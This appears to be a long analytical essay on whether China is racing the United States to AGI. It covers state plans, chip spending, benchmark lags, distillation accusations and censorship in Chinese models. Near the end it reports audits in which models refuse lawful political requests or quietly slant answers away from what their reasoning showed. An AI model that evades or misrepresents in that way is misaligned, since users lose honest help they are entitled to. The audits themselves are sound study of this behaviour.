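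Readers of the post also disagreed about how much one clause matters. One thought that half a sentence in a 140-page document showed that the people who wrote it did not grasp what AGI would mean. Another argued that five-year plans set top-level priorities that usually affect officials' promotions, which is a good reason to take the plan seriously in general. But Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that regional leaders are assessed on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A provincial governor who wants promotion has more reason to put AI into local factories than to fund an attempt at AGI that is unlikely to succeed.

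German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritising wide practical use of AI and treating it as a general-purpose technology, rather than concentrating only on the frontier. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* counted more than 50 references to AI in the draft plan. The plan's chapters on industry begin with upgrading traditional industries, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. A separate plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for three to five "general purpose large models" to be in deep use in factories.

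China's ambitions are still large. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China promises "extraordinary measures" in the plan to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, expects planners to bet heavily on AI, including humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and thinks Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The plans are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but only weak evidence that it wants to reach AGI first.

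### Money and chips

The large sums of public finance China has announced for AI are not clearly aimed at AGI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years in loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing for the whole AI industry, including chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, though its chairman named computing centres in China's eight official hubs as a priority. A third round of the state's semiconductor fund came to $47 billion, which military or ordinary economic reasons could also justify. An earlier AI "megaproject" had about $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects.

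The ChinaTalk debate sets Chinese sums against American ones. The figures date from early 2025 or before.

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Bank of China programme: $28 billion a year for the whole AI industry | Stargate: $100 billion a year intended, for AI data centres |
| Alibaba's planned cloud and AI hardware: $17.5 billion a year | Spending in 2024: Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
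| Alibaba's investment in Moonshot: $1 billion; Alibaba's and Tencent's in Zhipu: $341 million | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI: $14 billion |
| Most valuable major start-up, leaving out DeepSeek: $3.3 billion at most | OpenAI: $300 billion; Anthropic: $61.5 billion |

The two speakers explain the gap differently. The believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let them buy the chips. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small sites and left a lot of them underused. On this view, the constraint is a lack of investors who believe in AGI. The totals alone don't show who is right, because a country that wanted to race but had too few good chips would also spend less.

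Beijing's response to offers of American chips is better evidence of its intentions than a comparison of budgets. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi*, the host, Jordan Schneider, says Beijing does not much want American chips even when Washington offers them, and would rather let ByteDance and Alibaba go short while Chinese chipmakers catch up. That makes sense if Beijing expects the contest to last decades, since a government that expected AGI in two or three years would probably take every chip it could get. Schneider's account is one commentator's reading of Chinese policy.

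By the summer of 2026 there was still no sign of a single national cluster. Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to the report on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, writes that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. Paul Triolo, another contributor, expects the government to help divide the output of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC among Huawei and other chip designers. That would give officials more say over who gets compute, but it would still spread a scarce product among several firms rather than give it all to one project.

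### Secrecy and control of researchers

China's openness about AI suggests that it is not racing in secret, but it is weak evidence of what China would do if it got ahead. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, and Xi endorsed openness at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where he gave the keynote for the first time. Rendall and colleagues say that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. However, a country that is behind has good reasons to publish, because open models win users and developers abroad and it has no lead to give away.

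The policy might change. Graylin notes that Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meeting technology companies about restricting foreign access to the most capable ones. Yet the heads of the laboratories told him that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. He suggests that officials had not told the laboratories, disagreed among themselves, or had something narrower in mind. If Beijing restricts foreign access to its best models, that will be better evidence that it is racing than official speeches are, though a government might also do this to stop criminals from using a dangerous model.

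The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. A government racing to AGI would give such advice, but so would one in a trade war. Leading researchers still speak in public. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing in January 2026 where the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent compared China with the United States and argued about open models. The Tencent researcher, Yao Shunyu, had come from OpenAI.

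The Chinese state is gaining influence over AI companies by taking shares in them. Graylin reports that it now owns part of DeepSeek, and that investors expect the state to guarantee the company's long-term success. Central and local governments want shares in other start-ups too, but firms that hope to sell abroad often resist because state ownership puts off foreign customers. Of the Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek is the closest to a national project. But it plans to keep publishing its models, and the government may have bought its stake for reasons other than reaching AGI.

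### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI, and their leaders' stated ambitions match those of AI companies in San Francisco. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that "our destination is AGI". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, describes research on superintelligence and on how to keep it aligned with human aims, and wants his company to lead the world. Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

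Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gives a commercial reason for pursuing AGI, which he calls the company's ultimate goal and defines as AI that can do more than 80 per cent of what people can do. He argues that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than in the previous ten years combined. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that aim for superintelligence.

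Other Chinese executives are less keen. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. 01.AI, the investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, backed away from building foundation models. Liang complained that Chinese investors want quick profits and hesitate to support real innovation. DeepSeek's success changed some minds. Allen Zhu, a venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI delusional, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

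A Chinese founder who says "AGI" may also mean something less dramatic than an American would. Graylin found that the laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, whereas many Americans expect it to be a turning point in history. Wu's 80 per cent standard fits this definition. It is lower than matching the best humans at most cognitive tasks, and a company could meet it without giving its country power over anyone. Founders in both countries also have a reason to sound ambitious, because it attracts money and staff.

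Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build AGI, and their government supports them. That is enough to concern someone who cares only about who gets there first. But it does not show that the Chinese state itself is racing, and calls for an American Manhattan Project usually assume that it is.

### Who thinks China is racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He still considers it plausible, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI will at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke report that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers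 consider today's AI a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. They conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view but state it more cautiously. They find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. Their finding adds less than it seems to, because they rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh and on the ChinaTalk debate. They also cite a contrary October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

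The plans do support Anthropic's claim that the Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI. Jamestown goes further, arguing that Beijing is combining the spread of AI through the economy and the building of AGI in a single state-directed project, rather than choosing between them. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the AI Plus policy as proof that China does not want AGI, since a government can pursue both, and sales of ordinary AI can pay for research. But Jamestown's standard is so low that any government that promotes AI in general and also mentions AGI would count as being in the race.

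China's regulation also fits badly with racing as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months, while officials finished new rules, before releasing it to the public. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer calls this diplomatic talk meant to calm the Americans, which is possible. The wait is harder to dismiss, because it delayed a leading Chinese company when every developer was trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

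ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It also objected to the question, because "China" includes founders who dream of AGI, officials who want practical results and investors who keep changing their minds. It said its verdict would change if the government or major investors pooled resources and also changed their tone in public.

### Has 2026 changed the picture?

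Chinese models have come closer to the frontier, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, alarmed many Americans. This progress is evidence of China's capabilities, but only indirect evidence of its government's goals.

Xi's speech in Shanghai is the best recent evidence about the government. Loke reads its emphasis on openness and shared benefits as an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Schneider thinks it shows that China's leaders regard AI as a normal technology, which the country should make cheap and export widely. He is warier of the promises, which reminded him of Xi's 2017 Davos speech. That speech also stressed openness, and China later put heavy economic pressure on South Korea. In Shanghai, Xi was speaking to foreign governments and to Chinese researchers who fear a crackdown, so he had reason to sound open whatever he privately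 planned.

The five-year plan's clause on AGI, the state's share in DeepSeek and the talk of keeping models at home all point somewhat towards a state race, and there were fewer such signs a year earlier. But each has an ordinary explanation, and none comes with the concentration of money and chips that ChinaTalk said would change its view. It seems more likely than not that China's government is still trying to lead in AI generally, while some Chinese companies try to build AGI.

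This could change quickly. ChinaTalk's writers considered what might happen if a Chinese laboratory built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. In one scenario, the government takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the laboratory and releases only a weakened version to the public. Three of the writers gave this a 15 per cent chance. The main objection, from Aqib Zakaria, was that officials would first have to learn how powerful the model was and believe it, and then reverse everything Xi had just said about openness. Schneider did not doubt that they could reverse course, and pointed to the White House, which changed its tone about AI after seeing what Mythos could do.

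## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the gap measured?

American officials and executives often treat China's lag as a reason to hurry. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about AI risk, repeats his remark and puts the lag at about six and a half months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

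They would also have trouble agreeing on how large the lead is. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence said that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent, a record low. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the lag might be growing to nine months.

### Computing a lag

A Chinese model's lag is the time between the date an American model first reached a given score on a test and the release of the Chinese model that matched it. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, judged its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That model came out in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

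Other tests give the same model, GLM-5.2, a different lag. On hacking, CAISI judged it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a four-month lag on short hacking tasks. But in simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) reports the shortest lag, 3.4 months, using the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

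A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If American progress had just sped up, Z.ai might need much longer than 3.4 months to reach 60. Progress may have sped up in this way in hacking. UK AISI says that two American models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it has seen, and it warns that its lag figures don't show whether open-weight models will repeat them.

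### Why the estimates differ

Developers usually choose which benchmarks to publish, and their figures tend to make their models look better than they are. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to the company's figures. CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at eight months from a trend based on 16 benchmarks, nine of which it ran on V4 Pro.

CAISI uses a method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. An extra 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of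 the time.

The average combines very different results across subjects. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, so its lag on mathematics alone would have been short. But it scored 44 per cent on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software into another programming language, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. CAISI gives five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting would change the lag.

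CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, so it isn't neutral. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reran one of DeepSeek's own benchmarks to check that it had set up the model properly. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, also concludes from a comparison of public and private benchmark results that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post mentions that the private results may be biased in the other direction, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run the Chinese models badly.

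Evaluations of Moonshot's Kimi K3 disagreed in the same way in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) placed K3 well below the best American models at hacking, though above GLM-5.2.

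Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent is a difference in test scores, not a lag in time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. A gap of two points could mean a week of progress or a year, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Seven weeks later, the best Chinese model had 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one had 65, a gap of 28 per cent. Newer American models and a change in the index explain some of the difference between the 3 and 28 per cent gaps, but most of it probably comes from using a different test.

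Many writers use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. The two overlap heavily because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, but OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The research group Epoch AI measures the two gaps separately on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models from any country trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The second figure covers different models and a much shorter period, so the difference between the two is not evidence that China's lag has shrunk.

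All these estimates also depend on release dates. A company may keep a finished model to itself for months, or offer it only to selected customers, and CAISI's charts include only models that the public can use. If American companies hold their best models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, a measured lag of six months would be a real lag of nine. Outsiders don't know the delays on either side.

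The main estimates are these:

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
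| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models in general, a projection | Up to 9 months |

UK AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months in hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed by mid-2026. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggests that the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen, although Epoch and UK AISI use different tests. For general ability, six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the gap in mid-2026. The projection of nine months is much less certain than the measurements.

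### What a gap of four months means in use

Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, four months of progress is a little under 5 points. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored 145, a gap of about that size.

Yet Epoch reports an average gap of 8 points for open-weight models in early 2026, equal to nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Both figures can be right because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. The first closed model to pass a given score often exceeds it by several points. The lag is counted from that model's release date, so it leaves out the extra points. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 141 to 147, which spans about five months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means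 little.

A model that is four months behind is good enough for a lot of ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding jobs as the American models that companies pay for. Price can matter more than a small difference in benchmark scores. At advertised prices, one of UK AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The saving is much smaller when the comparison is with a cheap American model of similar ability. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

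The lag also limits how long defenders have to repair their software before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. A model well behind the frontier can still be used to attack software. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

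A model with a short average lag can also be completely unable to do the hardest tasks. The joint British and American assessment tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that let an intruder run any program, while Kimi K3 turned none. Kimi K3 did finish a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but that network had no active defenders.

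The lag could grow or shrink before anyone builds AGI, so these figures don't mean that China would build it four or eight months after the United States. They also don't measure adoption, where Kahl and Mitre think China has the advantage.

### Chinese research and talent

A country that only copies its rival can close the gap but not overtake it. To get ahead, Chinese developers would need better methods or more compute than American developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, considers how likely this is.

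Chinese companies have produced important ideas, and Ho gives two examples from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention compresses the information that a model keeps in memory while it generates text, which makes the model cheaper to run. Group relative policy optimization trains a model by trial and error. The model answers the same question several times, and the training rewards answers that score above the group's average, so developers don't need a second model to estimate how well each answer should score. Developers outside China have since adopted this method for their reasoning models.

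Still, Ho expects richer companies to find more new methods. The modern language model, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Testing an idea takes a lot of compute, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Counts of papers and citations can't show who is ahead in finding new methods, because the leading American companies keep many of their best methods secret.

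More than half of the world's best AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them now stay there. But those who leave for the United States rarely return. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Researchers of Chinese origin made up over a third of the top AI researchers in the United States that year.

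Higher pay gives researchers one reason to stay in America. Qian says that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Ho finds a smaller gap, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Chinese laboratories are also small. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, which makes its results impressive.

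Some Chinese developers are more pessimistic about China's progress than the Americans who fear it. Ho quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying the truth may be that the gap between the two countries "is actually widening".

### How distillation works

Another explanation, held by many American officials and developers, is that small laboratories with few chips stay so close by distilling American models.

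A company that wants to do this first needs access to the stronger model. Anthropic does not allow customers in China to use Claude, so a Chinese developer has to go through false accounts, resellers or intermediaries abroad. It asks mostly about the skills it wants, such as writing code or using software tools, and records the answers, along with the step-by-step reasoning where that is visible. It then trains its own model to predict these texts piece by piece, so the model doesn't have to find the solutions by trial and error.

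DeepSeek openly used the technique to train several smaller Alibaba models on R1's output. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. A student model with 32 billion parameters came close, at 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training needs only about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

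### Accusations and denials

Anthropic made the most detailed early accusation, in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek held just over 150,000 of these exchanges and Moonshot 3.4 million, according to the website dearhueman, and MiniMax held about 13 million, according to corsummit. If those counts are right, DeepSeek, the company that alarmed Americans most in 2025, accounted for about 1 per cent of the total.

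In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. 80,000 Hours reports a later figure from Anthropic of more than 151 million messages in three months.

The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of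 the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

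China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation baseless, according to Particle News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation to copy US AI models*, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry dismissed the September advisory as groundless. Several leading Chinese laboratories also dispute that they owe their progress to distillation.

Outsiders cannot easily judge between them because the American companies hold the account records. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it used the February accusation to argue for chip controls. However, its numbers are specific, and it gave some of them in a letter to senators, where a false claim could have serious consequences. Large-scale distillation probably happened. The claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development is much harder to support, since message counts do not measure how much a model improved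 by training on those messages.

Researchers sometimes try to detect copying from a model's behaviour. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Similar performance alone is weak evidence of copying, because models trained on much the same internet data and optimised for the same tests will often resemble each other.

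### How much of the small gap does distillation explain?

80,000 Hours says Chinese models should be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, twice the lag it reports. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, which is roughly equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Ho reaches a similar figure from experiments on smaller models. He thinks distillation could let a company match a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

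These estimates are rough. The six and a half months between the expected lag and the actual one reflect everything except compute, including DeepSeek's own methods and the ideas that Chinese researchers take from published American work. Chinese developers can copy a breakthrough without using the original model. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months. If distillation alone closed half the gap, these other causes would have contributed nothing.

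Beren (2026), in the blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, disagrees with the US agencies. Beren accepts that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model an excellent start, but thinks Chinese laboratories would keep advancing if they lost access. Ho lends this view some support by pointing out that a model usually has to learn from its own large-scale trial and error to reason well in many settings, so a developer still needs the equipment and skill to run that training.

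Distillation may also shrink the measured gap more than the real one. Ho warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, which would help explain why Chinese models look weaker on private tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. That is plausible, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against such requests, and a distilled model can't learn from answers that the original model refuses to give. But a model that had less training would also do poorly on difficult tasks, so K3's results don't prove that Moonshot used distillation.

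A partial test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation began in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American developers have been hiding more of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having trouble as a result. If Chinese models now fall further behind, that would support the view that distillation matters most, but it wouldn't prove it. Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it lacks chips.

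## Would a Chinese lead be worse for the world than an American one?

People who warn about a Chinese lead in AI usually make three claims together. They say the Chinese government would use AI to repress its own people, that it would use AI to dominate other countries, and that Chinese models would spread its values to users everywhere. Each claim needs its own evidence. A government that represses its own people may still be cautious abroad, and a chatbot's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is weak evidence of how an army would use drones.

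It also matters whether a harm depends on China being ahead. If the Chinese government could cause the same harm with the second-best AI in the world, an American lead would not prevent it.

### Repression at home

Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. It says that security agencies there use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that human officials could not achieve alone. Journalists and human rights groups had reported on this surveillance for years before the company raised the subject. Anthropic also says that Chinese exports of the technology have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. This claim is harder to assess, because governments that buy the technology to monitor their critics were presumably already intent on monitoring them.

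China's control over what AI can say is easier to check, because the government publishes its rules. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a 2023 regulation that requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering such a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The internet regulator ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, then reported that companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

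More capable AI would probably make repression easier and more thorough. Amodei's forecast that dictators would no longer need people to carry out their orders is reasonable. But a model six to eight months behind the world's best would be good enough to read everyone's messages. Doing so would take a great many chips, so a chip shortage might limit surveillance more than having a slightly weaker model would.

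### Power over other countries

Anthropic says Chinese military strategists hope to catch up with the US military, and eventually surpass it, by rebuilding their forces around AI, which they call "intelligentization". It also says the People's Liberation Army is buying DeepSeek models for cyberattacks and drone swarms. The company expects a government that controls a new targeting or hacking capability to deploy it within weeks.

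These purchases show that Chinese officers think commercial AI is useful, but not that the systems work in combat or that the government plans to attack anyone with them. The Pentagon reportedly uses commercial AI in its operations too.

Current Affairs criticises Amodei for focusing on whether a country is authoritarian, which describes how it treats its own people. It argues that foreigners should care more about whether the country is aggressive. The United States has a worse recent record than China of using force abroad. China claims Taiwan, puts economic pressure on its neighbours and, according to Anthropic, hacks governments and companies around the world, but it has fought far fewer wars.

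The best reply is that China may have been restrained because it was weaker. The United States has been the strongest military power for decades, so its record shows how it behaves in that position. China has faced a stronger state that might stop it, and a decisive lead in AI would remove that check. This is a serious objection, but it relies on a general expectation about powerful states rather than evidence about China, and the same expectation applies to an America with superintelligence.

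### What Chinese models refuse to say

The third claim is the easiest to test. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. Most questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects the government censors, and 30 were less sensitive. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Baidu's 32 per cent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

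DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on the less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 regulation took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot establish the cause. Both own shares in American technology companies and say this did not influence the study's design.

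Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a better-controlled test on newer models, four Chinese and four American. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place by changing only the city names and the word for the government. The models refused these shares of the English requests:

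| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

The American models were also more cautious about China, and the study does not establish why. But they refused none of the requests set in democracies, including those set in Washington and Atlanta, so they showed no sign of shielding their own government. For users outside China, the most important finding is probably that Chinese models refused 24 per cent of requests for help with peaceful politics in democracies, even though those requests had nothing to do with China.

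The requests also varied in whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to express an opinion. Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise and 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. The gap was smaller for American models, which refused 15 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Chinese models refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship likewise found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but acted quickly against anything that might bring people together.

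Liu and colleagues also compared political requests that would help an authoritarian ruler, such as rigging an election or planning a coup, with harmful but nonpolitical requests. The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but a gap at least that large would turn up about a quarter of the time if the eight models were sorted into two groups of four at random. In a related test, several Chinese models were among the most likely to refuse such political requests when asked directly. So the Chinese models seem to protect the Chinese government in particular, and there is little sign that they promote dictatorship in general.

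### Slant without refusal

Counting refusals misses some of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but frequent differences between the model's reasoning and its final answer, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people. Liu and colleagues found that 23 per cent of answers to political requests in Chinese avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English.

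NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. CAISI isn't neutral, but this result agrees with the academic studies. In a later test with more questions, NIST (2025) scored models by the percentage of Communist Party talking points they agreed with. Such a test cannot detect a slant towards Washington. American models also have contested habits, such as giving carefully balanced answers on whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, which people on both sides may find slanted.

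Chinese censorship can also spread to models made elsewhere. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model may inherit the restrictions, and would have to notice them before it could retrain the model to remove them.

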